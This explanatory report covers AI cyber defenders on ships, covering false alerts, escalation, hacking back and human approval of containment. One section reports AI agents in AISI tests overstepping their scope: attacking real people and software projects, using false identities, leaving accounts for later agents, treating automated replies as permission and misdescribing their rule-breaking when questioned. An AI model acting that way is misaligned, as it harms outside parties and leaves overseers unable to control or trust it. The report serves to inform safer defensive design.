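- **Sample size:** With 40 episodes, GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 68% to 91%. The gap between it and Sonnet 4.5 is probably real, but several of the smaller gaps in the table may be chance.
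- **No quiet days:** Every scenario contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often an agent would cut something off when nothing was wrong.
- **Planted text:** Every scenario also contained text intended to mislead the agent, and some of the wrong actions may have been responses that the attacker provoked.
- **Settings:** OpenSec limited each answer to 600 tokens (word fragments) and did not ask for extra reasoning. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used none, while Kimi K2.5 reasoned by default. More reasoning might improve some of the scores, although Kimi's aim was no better for it.

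GPT-5.2's correct actions outnumbered its wrong ones by about two to one, so the author went too far in writing that an agent with an 82.5% false positive rate would create more incidents than it resolves. That ratio may be tolerable in an office but unacceptable on a machinery network. All of these models date from February 2026 or earlier, so an owner choosing a defender now would need newer results.

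### An alert in a narrow channel

In a hypothetical scenario, a container ship is moving through a narrow channel at 8 knots with a pilot aboard. The engine lever on the bridge sends commands through a machinery controller on the ship's control network.

1. The pilot orders several speed changes in quick succession. The defender learned what is normal mostly in the open sea, where the lever hardly moves, so it raises an alert on the controller.
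2. The owner has allowed autonomous response on this network. The defender isolates the controller within seconds.
3. The bridge loses remote control of the engine, and alarms sound on the bridge and in the engine room. The propeller keeps turning at the last speed ordered.
4. The pilot asks for dead slow. The officer moves the lever, nothing changes, and the officer telephones the engine control room.
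5. An engineer goes to the controls beside the engine, takes over there and reports ready. From then on, the officer passes each order by telephone.

If the changeover takes three minutes, the ship covers about 740 metres at a speed that nobody on the bridge can change. The crew can still steer, and the ship may come through safely if the channel ahead is clear. But if the pilot needs to slow down for a ship blocking the way, the crew has a serious problem.

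The third step reflects a US design regulation for these controls, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Remote propulsion-control systems*. If remote control fails, the engine must keep its speed and direction of thrust until someone takes manual control or stops it with the manual safety trip, and the failure must set off alarms on the bridge and in the machinery spaces. A ship with remote propulsion control must also have manual controls at the engine that work independently of the remote system and can override every remote position.

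Keeping the engine running is usually safer than stopping it, because a rudder works much better when the propeller pushes water over it. But an owner should test whether the control system responds to a disconnection by the defender as it would to a breakdown. A controller might instead treat missing data as a dangerous reading and shut the engine down.

The alert in this scenario was false, but a true alert would have led to the same five steps. Containing the compromised machine would still have left the bridge unable to slow the ship.

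When the ship is at anchor with its engine stopped, the same isolation disconnects a lever that nobody is using. The engineers have time to examine the controller, and a false alert might lose them an hour. Some risk remains, because a ship whose anchor drags in a storm may need its engine quickly. In bad weather, someone would have to stand by at the local controls until the bridge lever was reconnected.

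### The Dali blackout

The container ship Dali's loss of power and propulsion in Baltimore shows how little time a crew may have to respond. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2025) attributes the accident, which involved no cyberattack or AI defender, to a loose wire.

The 300-metre ship was leaving the harbour on 26 March 2024 when a signal wire lost its connection in the main switchboard. A circuit breaker opened and cut power to the lights, the steering pumps and the pump that supplied cooling water to the main engine. The engine shut down automatically because the cooling water pressure was low.

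The crew restored power after 58 seconds, but a second blackout followed because a pump supplying fuel to the generators had not restarted. The ship swung towards a bridge pier 60 metres outside the channel and struck it about four minutes after the first blackout. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers.

Manual controls and backup systems protect a ship only if the crew has time to use them. The NTSB judged that the engineers had restored power promptly after the first blackout. It also found that the pilots and bridge team had tried to change the ship's path but could not do so effectively because the ship lost propulsion so close to the bridge.

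The engine's automatic shutdown was meant to protect the engine, and it met the standards in force when the ship was built. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that it had endangered the ship. A defender could make the same mistake by isolating an infected controller while the ship is in a channel, protecting one machine but endangering the vessel.

The breakers feeding the low-voltage system, however, were in manual mode. Automatic mode would have restored power in 10 seconds instead of 58. This would have given the crew more time to recover propulsion, though it would not have prevented either blackout. Automation is easier to justify when it restores a function the ship needs than when it removes one.

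The Dali lost far more functions than the ship in the channel scenario, where the lights, the steering and the engine itself kept working. Containing a single controller would not normally cause a failure that severe, but a defender that cut off a whole switch, or several power-management controllers together, might come closer to causing one.

### The harm of waiting

Leaving an infected controller connected can also put a ship in danger. An intruder who controls the engine might order full speed in a channel or interfere with the engine's lubricating oil, and either could be worse than a control lever that does not respond. A false alert does more harm if it leads the crew to ignore the next one, which may be real.

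The OpenSec results show that excessive caution can let attacks progress. In 15 of its 40 episodes, Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report without containing anything. The attacker reached the data-theft stage every time. The benchmark deducts no points for a missed containment, so a model with a low false positive rate on it may still have let many attacks succeed.

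A ship's crew can sometimes avoid choosing between acting at once and leaving the intruder alone. In the channel scenario, the officer could send an engineer to the local controls as soon as the alert appeared, and the defender could isolate the controller once the engineer was ready. The bridge would then be without control for seconds instead of minutes.

The delay would give the intruder about three more minutes. If the infection doubled every 5 minutes, it would grow by about half in that time ($2^{3/5} \approx 1.5$). That may be acceptable when the attacker is still exploring the network. If the attacker is already changing the engine's settings, immediate isolation may be safer even with nobody at the local controls. An owner could also station an engineer at those controls before the ship enters a difficult channel, so the crew would be ready for a failure caused by an attack, a false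 alert or a loose wire.

### Actions cheap enough to automate

Addington recommends automating low-risk, reversible steps and asking a person about ambiguous or high-impact ones. His prototype, Agent-Lock, is ordinary software that checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. He compared it with an unrestricted GPT-4 agent in 50 synthetic incidents on office-style networks, running each incident five times.

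The unrestricted agent took a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of the trials involving unusual but harmless events. With the checks in place, the rate fell to zero, while successful responses to real threats fell only from 98% to 94%. This is a good trade-off, but the test is weak because only 15 of the incidents were harmless anomalies and the same person wrote the checks and assembled the cases.

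The table applies Addington's principle to a ship. The answers are judgements, and the wiring of a particular vessel could change them.

| Action | Harm if the alert was false | Automate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save logs and increase recording | Extra storage and network traffic | Yes, though engineers should test it on old controllers first |
| Quarantine an email attachment | A document arrives late | Yes |
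| Block one outside internet address | The ship loses contact with one service | Usually, with exceptions for the satellite provider and the shore team |
| Disconnect one office computer | Paperwork waits | Usually on a ship; not for a computer that runs cargo operations in a terminal |
| Block new connections from the office network to the machinery network | Reports or remote maintenance stop | Often, if the crew can run the machinery without that link |
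| Disconnect one of two identical operator consoles | The crew loses its spare | In port or at anchor; under way, only if the other console is working and someone is watching it |
| Cut off a propulsion, steering or power controller | The bridge loses remote control, or the ship loses the function itself | Not in confined waters |

Blocking new connections between the office (IT) and machinery (OT) networks may be the most useful item. In the tanker campaign, intruders reportedly moved from IT to OT, and this block could stop such a move while leaving the bridge in control of the engine. It would do little about an intruder already inside the machinery network.

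Actions that each do little harm can also add up. Disconnecting one office computer causes little disruption, but a defender that disconnects twelve in a minute may leave the crew with no way to read cargo documents or contact the company. A limit on each action would not prevent that, so the owner would also need to limit the total.

An action is reversible only if someone can reverse it in time. If the defender disables the chief engineer's account while the satellite link is down, and only the team ashore can restore it, the engineer may stay locked out for hours. Before automating any action, the owner should have the crew practise undoing it with the link disconnected.

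## How automated response can escalate

An incident escalates when it grows in scope or severity, or affects more parties. If a defender wrongly cuts off one console, the harm may stop there. The incident escalates if the defender then cuts off five more machines as a result, if defenders on sixty other ships make the same mistake, or if the response damages a third party's computer. An incident can escalate in the same ways even when the first response is correct.

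| Route | How the incident grows | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within one network | The side effects of containment look like further attack | Argued for AI defenders; observed in an electricity grid with simpler automatic protection |
| Across a fleet or port | Ships with the same rule or model make the same error together | Observed on land with a faulty security update; argued for containment decisions |
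| Into other people's computers | A defender strikes a machine that the attacker only borrowed, or an agent ignores its limits | Observed with a self-spreading program and with AI agents on attack tasks; no public report involves an AI defender |
| Between states | A government blames the wrong attacker, or reads an automated naval action as hostile | Misleading clues observed; language models' crisis decisions simulated; the rest argued |

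### Feedback within one network

Machines on a control network depend on one another, so isolating one can make others behave strangely. On a hypothetical ship, a data server collects readings from the machinery controllers and passes them to six operator consoles.

1. The defender isolates the server after an alert, which may be true or false.
2. The consoles stop receiving readings. Their software retries the connection repeatedly, then searches the network for a backup server.
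3. The defender learned its baseline while the server was running. Malware also searches networks for other machines, so the defender flags two consoles and isolates them.
4. An engineer who has lost his usual console logs in at another one with an emergency account. The defender has no record of anyone using that account and disables it.

The ship has now lost a server, two consoles and an engineer's access. In the log, this looks like an attack that has reached three machines and an account, so further containment seems reasonable.

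Limiting the defender to one isolation on the machinery network until a person has reviewed it would break this chain at the third step. The defender could raise alerts about the consoles but not cut them off. The consoles would then find the backup server and stop searching, and the apparent attack would end by itself. However, a real intruder on several machines would lose only one of them before the review, and an intruder who knew about the limit might provoke a harmless isolation first to use it up.

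Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further isolations each one causes. If that number averages $R$, and $R$ is below 1, a single isolation leads to an expected total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

Suppose each isolation disturbs six other machines and the defender misreads each disturbance 15% of the time. Each isolation then triggers an average of $R = 6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$ more, and one isolation grows into ten on average. If the defender can identify which machines depend on the one it has cut off, and misreads only 5% of the disturbances, $R$ falls to 0.3 and the average total to about 1.4. When $R$ is 1 or more, the chain may continue until someone stops it or few machines remain.

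Protective equipment has caused this kind of escalation without any AI. On 14 August 2003, an automatic relay in Ohio disconnected a major power line that had no fault. Other lines had already failed, shifting their load onto this one, and the resulting high current and low voltage matched the relay's setting for a short circuit. The disconnection pushed the load onto other lines, more relays tripped, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

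No public report describes an AI defender on a ship setting off new alerts through its own containment actions and then responding to them. The published BMT experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because false alerts in the IPMSRL simulator occur at random. A defender trained there would not learn that its own containment can cause the next alert.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. On a ship, that requires an accurate list of which machines depend on which, and a refit can make that list wrong.

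### One error across a fleet or port

If a company installs the same AI defender on every ship, all the ships can make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 60 ships has a 1% chance per day of wrongly cutting off its satellite router. If the errors are independent, an average of 0.6 ships lose their routers each day, and the chance that ten or more lose them on the same day is less than one in a billion. If all the errors come from one shared rule, the average is still 0.6, but all 60 ships lose their routers together on one day in a hundred. A shore team that could help one crew by telephone would then be unable to call any of them.

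The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a shared error of this kind, although the faulty update crashed computers rather than causing wrong containment decisions. A faulty decision rule could be harder to spot because the computers would keep running and each ship's log would record what looked like a successful defence.

Automatic sharing of findings can also cause escalation. If one ship's defender labels a port's new booking server as malicious and shares that label with the fleet, every ship may block the server. The terminal's own defender might then detect dozens of ships disconnecting and reconnecting through unfamiliar addresses, and block them in turn. Neither the shipping company nor the terminal would have the records to see the whole loop.

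Sharing warnings is also one of the best reasons to connect a fleet's defenders. The tanker intruders reportedly got into many ships the same way, so a prompt warning from the first victim might have protected the others. A company could keep most of that benefit by letting a warning from another ship raise an alert but not trigger containment. Requiring a matching warning from a second ship would add little if both ships run the same model, because both could make the same mistake.

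### Active defence and hacking back

Active defence covers measures that go beyond blocking and repair. Some, such as decoy machines that waste an intruder's time, stay inside the owner's network. Others reach outside it with legal authority, as when a company gets a court order to take over internet domains that malware uses. Hacking back means entering or disrupting someone else's computer without permission to stop an attack, recover stolen data or punish the attacker.

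The address an attack appears to come from often belongs to another victim. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of American routers in homes and small offices. Hackers whom the US government linked to China had used the routers as relays to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. A defender that struck back at the apparent source would have hit one of these homes or offices. A compromised firewall on a tanker could also serve as a relay, and a port's defender might retaliate by cutting off the tanker's satellite link.

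A program meant to help can still do damage when it runs on machines its author doesn't control. In August 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's security patch. Its search for more computers created so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' shore network. Welchia followed fixed rules and had no AI model that an attacker could deceive, but it shows that automatic counter-intrusion can disrupt networks when nobody can call it back.

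The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no exception for victims of an attack who hack back. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection for defensive measures on their own networks, but excluded measures that enter or substantially harm someone else's system without consent.

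American legislators have tried to loosen these rules. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have protected some companies from prosecution if they notified the FBI before entering an attacker's computer, but neither became law. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed letting the president issue letters of marque against cybercriminals. Such letters once licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels.

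A licence from one country would not necessarily make a ship's response legal in another. For example, the owner of a Liberian-flagged tanker managed from Greece could break German law by entering a relay in Germany, even if US law allowed it.

Supporters of active defence argue that governments cannot help every victim, and the Coast Guard's limited reach in the tanker campaign is an example. A victim who follows an intruder immediately may find evidence that would be gone by the time the police had a warrant. Attackers who keep losing servers must also spend time and money replacing them, which might discourage some.

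Opponents of striking back reply that victims often misidentify the attacker, may destroy evidence that the police need, and may provoke a worse attack from someone already inside their network. Ships are poorly placed for such a fight because they carry few specialists and an angry intruder might reach their machinery. An attacker who knows that a defender strikes back automatically can also route an attack through a hospital or a rival company to make the defender strike it.

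For a ship, the case against striking back is much stronger. Attacking the computer at the other end of a connection rarely protects the crew better than closing the connection at the ship's own firewall, which is faster and legal. Collecting evidence from the servers used in the attack may be worthwhile, but investigators ashore can do that with legal authority and time to check who owns them.

### AI agents that exceeded their scope

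An owner may forbid a defender to act outside the ship's network, but a language-model agent might not stay within that limit. The best evidence of this comes from attack tests on land. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes how some of those models acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

AISI gave agents a simulated network to break into and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for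 its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

By these figures, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because one agent took most of the out-of-scope actions in a single sustained effort, and the runs influenced each other. That agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A company running one defender on each of its ships should therefore consider what the defenders can leave for one another to read.

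The instructions were not entirely clear. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems outside it. According to AISI, the prompt did not specifically tell agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. But agents sometimes exceeded their scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

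Clearer instructions did not fully prevent unauthorised attacks in tests of GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, AISI reported that the model attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates for completed attacks as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

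GPT-6 Astra often asked permission before acting. When it received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A ship's AI defender could make the same error if it received an out-of-office message from the duty officer.

Some models may have behaved differently because they treated the targets as part of an exercise, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September results. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports four incidents in which the company's models reached the real internet after a testing partner's misconfiguration, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

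AISI tested this explanation by giving Mythos 5 summaries of its work that stated the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful but continued anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

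An owner also can't rely on asking the agent afterwards whether it broke the rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes went out of scope or broke the rules of a cyber task. When questioned, the models described those actions as wrong less than half the time. In *When AI Agents Go Off Script*, Bazalgette (2026) suggests that one reason agents break rules is that they may treat "permission denied" only as a sign that one method has failed, while a person understands it as a prohibition. Bazalgette works for Darktrace, which sells software to monitor agents, but the AISI results fit his description.

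All of this is indirect evidence about defenders, because the agents were ordered to break into something, earned no points for restraint, and had attack tools that a defender would not need. A defender's task is to keep a network running, and the owner can restrict it to a few commands. In another AISI test, two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. That result shows skill at attack, which gives owners a reason to want better defences but does not show how an AI defender would perform.

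The findings still matter because a shipping company might build its defender on one of these general-purpose models. A defender told to remove an intruder whatever the consequences, but without the access to do so, would be in a similar position to an agent given an impossible task. Nobody has published a test of whether it would respond the same way.

### Misread signals between states

A defender can contain an infected machine without knowing who infected it, but attribution, or identifying who is responsible for an attack, matters once someone wants to retaliate. Officials have not settled who was responsible for the tanker campaign. In 2019, the NCSC and the US National Security Agency reported that Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them in its own operations. Victims who traced those intrusions to Iranian equipment could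 have blamed the wrong country.

Shared AI tools make it even harder to identify attackers. Both spies and financially motivated criminals have used ARTEX, an openly available system of AI agents that carries out intrusions, since August 2026. Darktrace's analysts found suspected ARTEX activity in several customers' networks and concluded that identifying the tool does not reliably identify the attacker. The author's public copy of ARTEX disappeared in October, but other copies remain available.

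A language-model defender might write "Iranian attack" in its summary because the tool or network address resembles one from an earlier case. If the ship's master forwards the summary to the company, and the company forwards it to a navy, each reader has less of the original evidence than the one before. The ship's owner could instead have the defender report the tool, the address and the time, and leave investigators to identify the attacker.

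A warship's defender could also create a false signal itself. Suppose two navies are watching each other in a narrow strait, and the defender on one ship responds to an intrusion by cutting off the satellite terminal and the AIS transmitter. The other navy doesn't know that this is a defensive measure. It sees a warship vanish from its tracking display and stop answering messages, as a ship preparing to attack might do. Warships often sail with AIS switched off, so the silence alone should not cause alarm, but it could add to other suspicions.

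No public account describes this scenario happening. The defenders in BMT's simulator can act only on the ship's own machines, so their actions could alarm another state only indirectly. A naval system allowed to disrupt foreign servers would be far more dangerous, because it could damage a computer in a country that had no part in the attack.

### Language models in crisis simulations

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about a later stage, when an AI system advises leaders on how to respond to an incident. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to full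 nuclear war.

The models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. They sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose to give way or withdraw. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Deadlines also changed the results greatly. Claude won all its open-ended games but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to 75%. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may behave quite differently when a ship has ten minutes to respond.

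The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident, so the opponent had to judge whether the move was deliberate. This closely resembles the incident in the strait.

Elbaum and Panter found that simple changes can make a model much less aggressive (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version ten times.

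| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, high randomness | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation added | – | −8% |
| Model told to write down how to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Randomness reduced almost to zero | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model told to write down ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that earlier alarming findings depended partly on how researchers set up the models. However, they tested only one small model, started from a peaceful scenario, and did not measure whether the countries achieved anything besides restraint. Even the two most effective changes left some escalation on the final day, with scores of about 6.5 and 6.7, against 11.1 for the original version.

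The two studies are too different to show whether the same instructions would have restrained the models in Payne's games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also points out that Payne ran every game in English, while opposing governments may well use models in different languages. More importantly for ships, the models in both studies played national leaders with armies and missiles. Neither study included human officers who could question a model's advice, or a defender that could only disconnect machines.

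In a real strait, the two crews could also talk by VHF radio, which ships carry for direct calls between bridges. An officer could explain that a loss of signals was a fault, but only if the navy had given the defender no access to the radio.

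## Human approval of defensive actions

A person who checks a defender's proposed action may stop it from isolating a healthy machine, or a compromised one at the wrong moment. But the check takes time, and it helps only if the person is awake, reachable and able to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### Four ways to involve a person

If an AI defender tries to disconnect an operator console on a ship at 03:00, what happens next depends on which of four approval arrangements the owner has chosen.

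| Arrangement | What the defender does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Sends a request and waits | The console stays connected, and any intruder stays on it |
| Veto period | Announces that it will disconnect the console in five minutes unless someone objects | The defender disconnects the console |
| Advance approval | Disconnects the console if the action falls within limits that a named person set earlier | Inside the limits, the defender needs no answer; outside them, it must ask or do nothing |
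| Review afterwards | Disconnects the console and reports it | The console stays disconnected until someone restores it or a time limit expires |

Only approval before each action is human approval in the strict sense, because under the other three arrangements the defender can act on a case that no human has looked at.

A crew working with a pilot in a channel is unlikely to read a message about disconnecting a console. If the defender needs the crew's approval and gets no reply, the intruder stays in place. If the defender acts unless the crew vetoes the action in time, it disconnects the console when the crew may be relying on it. A veto period therefore suits actions that do little harm when they are wrong, such as disconnecting an office computer, but is dangerous for machinery controls.

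Unanswered requests should pass to a second person after a set time and then expire. Otherwise an officer might approve a 03:00 request hours later, when the ship is approaching port. Only a deliberate answer from a named person should count as approval, since AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes advance approval as an "action envelope". An accountable person defines which actions the machine may take at full speed. These actions must all be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people audit them later. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if they can't wait, the machine must not take them. On a ship, this would stop a defender from isolating a propulsion controller without approval, even while an intruder was changing the engine's settings.

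People may also avoid making the decisions that advance approval requires. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group reviewed each action individually. Another set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

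The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why this group approved more. But a shipowner who offers "ask" as an option may get rules that mostly postpone decisions.

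If people review defensive actions only after they are taken, a mistaken action can stay in effect until someone reviews it. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a catalogue of permitted actions for industrial control systems, listing the approval each action needs, its maximum duration and how to reverse it. A maximum duration limits the harm from a mistake that nobody reviews, but when it expires, a machine that is still infected could be reconnected.

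### Who could approve

No single person on a ship or ashore is likely to know everything needed for the decision. The table describes typical roles, though crews and training vary.

| Person | Knows best | May not know | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | The traffic, the weather and what the voyage can tolerate | Whether the logs show an intrusion | Aboard, but perhaps asleep or busy on the bridge |
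| Chief engineer | What the machinery needs, and whether someone can run it locally | Whether the logs show an intrusion; what is happening around the ship | Aboard, but perhaps away from a screen |
| Electro-technical officer | How the control equipment is wired and how to reconnect it | How attackers behave | Aboard, if the ship carries one |
| Security operations centre | Attack patterns and alerts from other ships | What the crew is doing at that moment | Day and night, but only while the link works |

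*Annex 2 Guidelines Cyber Risk Management*, published by a ship registry, makes a similar distinction between IT staff, who should understand vulnerabilities and protective measures, and operational and technical staff, who should understand how losing a critical system affects safety. The guidelines also make compliance with cyber procedures part of the master's existing responsibility and authority.

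The security centre is therefore best placed to judge whether an alarm is real, and the crew to judge what harm containment would do. A shore analyst working alone might follow the standard advice for systems on land and isolate affected machines, perhaps also powering them down. *Cyber Pirates Ahoy!* (2022) warns that this may be difficult or impossible on a ship.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) would require two approvals for the most consequential actions. Requiring approval from both the chief engineer and the security centre, for example, would combine their knowledge but make a timely answer less likely. If each has an independent 80% chance of answering within five minutes, there is a 64% chance that both do and a 96% chance that at least one does. An owner could require both approvals for machinery controls and accept either one for an office computer.

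Each approver should also get a question they can answer. In *Batten the Hatches* (2026), US military mariners described responding to a suspected cyberattack by making the ship safe first and diagnosing the cause later. An officer with those habits will know whether the ship can do without a console for an hour, but may struggle to say whether the console is infected.

Crews can also contain an infection themselves. Marine Technology Magazine (2024) describes an exercise aboard the Sikuliaq. The organisers taped a printed ransomware message over a console in the engine control room, and the engineers disconnected the infected computer, shut it down and relied on a parallel one. They did well, but a ransomware message is much easier to recognise than an intrusion with no obvious signs.

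### When the satellite link is down

If only the security centre can approve defensive actions, every request goes unanswered when the ship loses its link to the centre. Approval authority then has to pass to someone aboard, whom the owner needs to name before the voyage.

When a ship loses its link to shore, a safer rule is to leave the defender's list of automatic actions unchanged, or to remove any that only the shore team can undo. If the defender were instead given more freedom because nobody ashore could help, an intruder who knew this could cut the link and then provoke a harmful response that the shore team could neither see nor reverse.

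*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) examines a severe version of this problem. In its scenario, a submarine technician handles weapons and nearby vessels while also watching a network of almost a thousand machines. The conditions that keep the technician busiest can also prevent contact with shore. The proposed system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of vessels nearby. It would hold back minor alerts when the workload was high, but lower the threshold for raising an alert when outside connections made an attack more likely.

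A merchant ship could make a similar estimate from its speed, position and surrounding traffic. The submarine system is only a concept, and Conklin and colleagues hypothesize a link between such data and the quality of human review.

An owner can measure more directly whether approval would arrive in time. Kang and colleagues propose using records to estimate the chance that a qualified person intervenes before a deadline. If a company held 20 unannounced drills and got an answer within five minutes in 14 of them, its estimate would be 70%. Drills at night, in port and in heavy traffic would probably give different figures, so a single average could mislead.

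### When acting at once is justified

Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is true, $H(d)$ the extra harm an intruder does during a delay $d$, and $C$ the cost of needless containment. Acting at once prevents $H(d)$ if the alarm is true and incurs $C$ if it is false. It is therefore justified on average when

$$p \times H(d) > (1-p) \times C$$

At $p = 8.7\%$, the share of true alarms in the earlier fleet example, $H(d)$ must be about 10.5 times $C$.

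In an invented example, each infected machine causes one unit of harm, cutting off a healthy machine causes two, and the number of infected machines doubles every 5 minutes. Starting from one infected machine, a delay of $d$ minutes adds $H(d) = 2^{d/5} - 1$ units of harm. On an ordinary day, when the probability $p$ that a suspected machine is infected is 8.7%, asking a person before cutting it off is better if the answer arrives within about 22 minutes. If investigators have confirmed an intruder and $p$ has risen to 83%, the answer must arrive within about two and a half minutes.

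*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a simulation of a large technology company's networks in which containment took a median of 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert and 8.9 minutes when it was automatic. A delay of about 20 minutes would be just acceptable on the ordinary day in the example but far too long during the confirmed intrusion. The simulation covered an office and data-centre environment, and reaching a ship's engineer could take longer or shorter.

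In the same simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity, so $p$ for those actions was 87.5%. At that level, acting immediately is justified if waiting for approval would do more than about a seventh as much harm as needless containment. An owner can raise $p$ by allowing automatic action only for the strongest alarms.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **A correct answer:** the person replies after the delay $d$ and always decides correctly.
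- **Equal cost now and later:** containing a machine that really is infected does the same harm at either time. This is false in a channel if waiting gives an engineer time to reach the local controls, and it makes waiting more attractive.
- **A common scale:** the owner can compare $H(d)$ with $C$ and cares about the average result. An owner may reasonably reject a small chance of losing the ship even when the average favours taking it.
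- **A reliable estimate of $p$:** an attacker who plants false alerts lowers the true value without the owner knowing.

### How well people judge AI advice

The assumption that people decide correctly is weak. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, by following its wrong advice or overlooking problems it missed. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested this with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial.

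Each analyst classified 25 reported emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict, a short reason for it, and information about how often its verdicts were right. Each set included two emails that the agent mislabelled, one malicious and one harmless. Bono created these errors because the agent had made none on the original emails.

When the agent wrongly labeled malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. When the agent wrongly labeled an email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, but 48% of those without AI made the same mistake, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

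Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. This is fair, but analysts who accept about half of all false alarms are still a poor safeguard against needless containment. They were also much worse at catching attacks that the agent had missed. Approval requests can't help with those attacks, because a defender only sends a request when it detects something.

The decision rule can include these errors. Let $a$ be the share of true alarms that the approver accepts, $b$ the share of false alarms that the approver accepts, and $M$ the harm when the approver wrongly rejects a true alarm. Acting at once is then justified when

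$$p\,[aH(d) + (1-a)M] > (1-p)(1-b)\,C$$

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts accepted 88% of its true alarms and 54% of its false ones. With those values and $p$ at 8.7%, acting without approval does less expected harm once $H(d)$ exceeds about 4.8 times $C$, even if rejecting a true alarm does no more harm than delaying it. If a rejection does ten times as much harm as the delay, the threshold falls to about 2.3 times $C$. The analysts were sorting emails, not protecting a ship, so these numbers only illustrate how much human error can matter. They are also a reason for an owner to improve the approver's information and training before giving up on approval.

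People can trust AI too little as well as too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification and then received AI advice. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If a ship's crew discounted correct advice to disconnect an intruder, the intruder would keep its access to the network.

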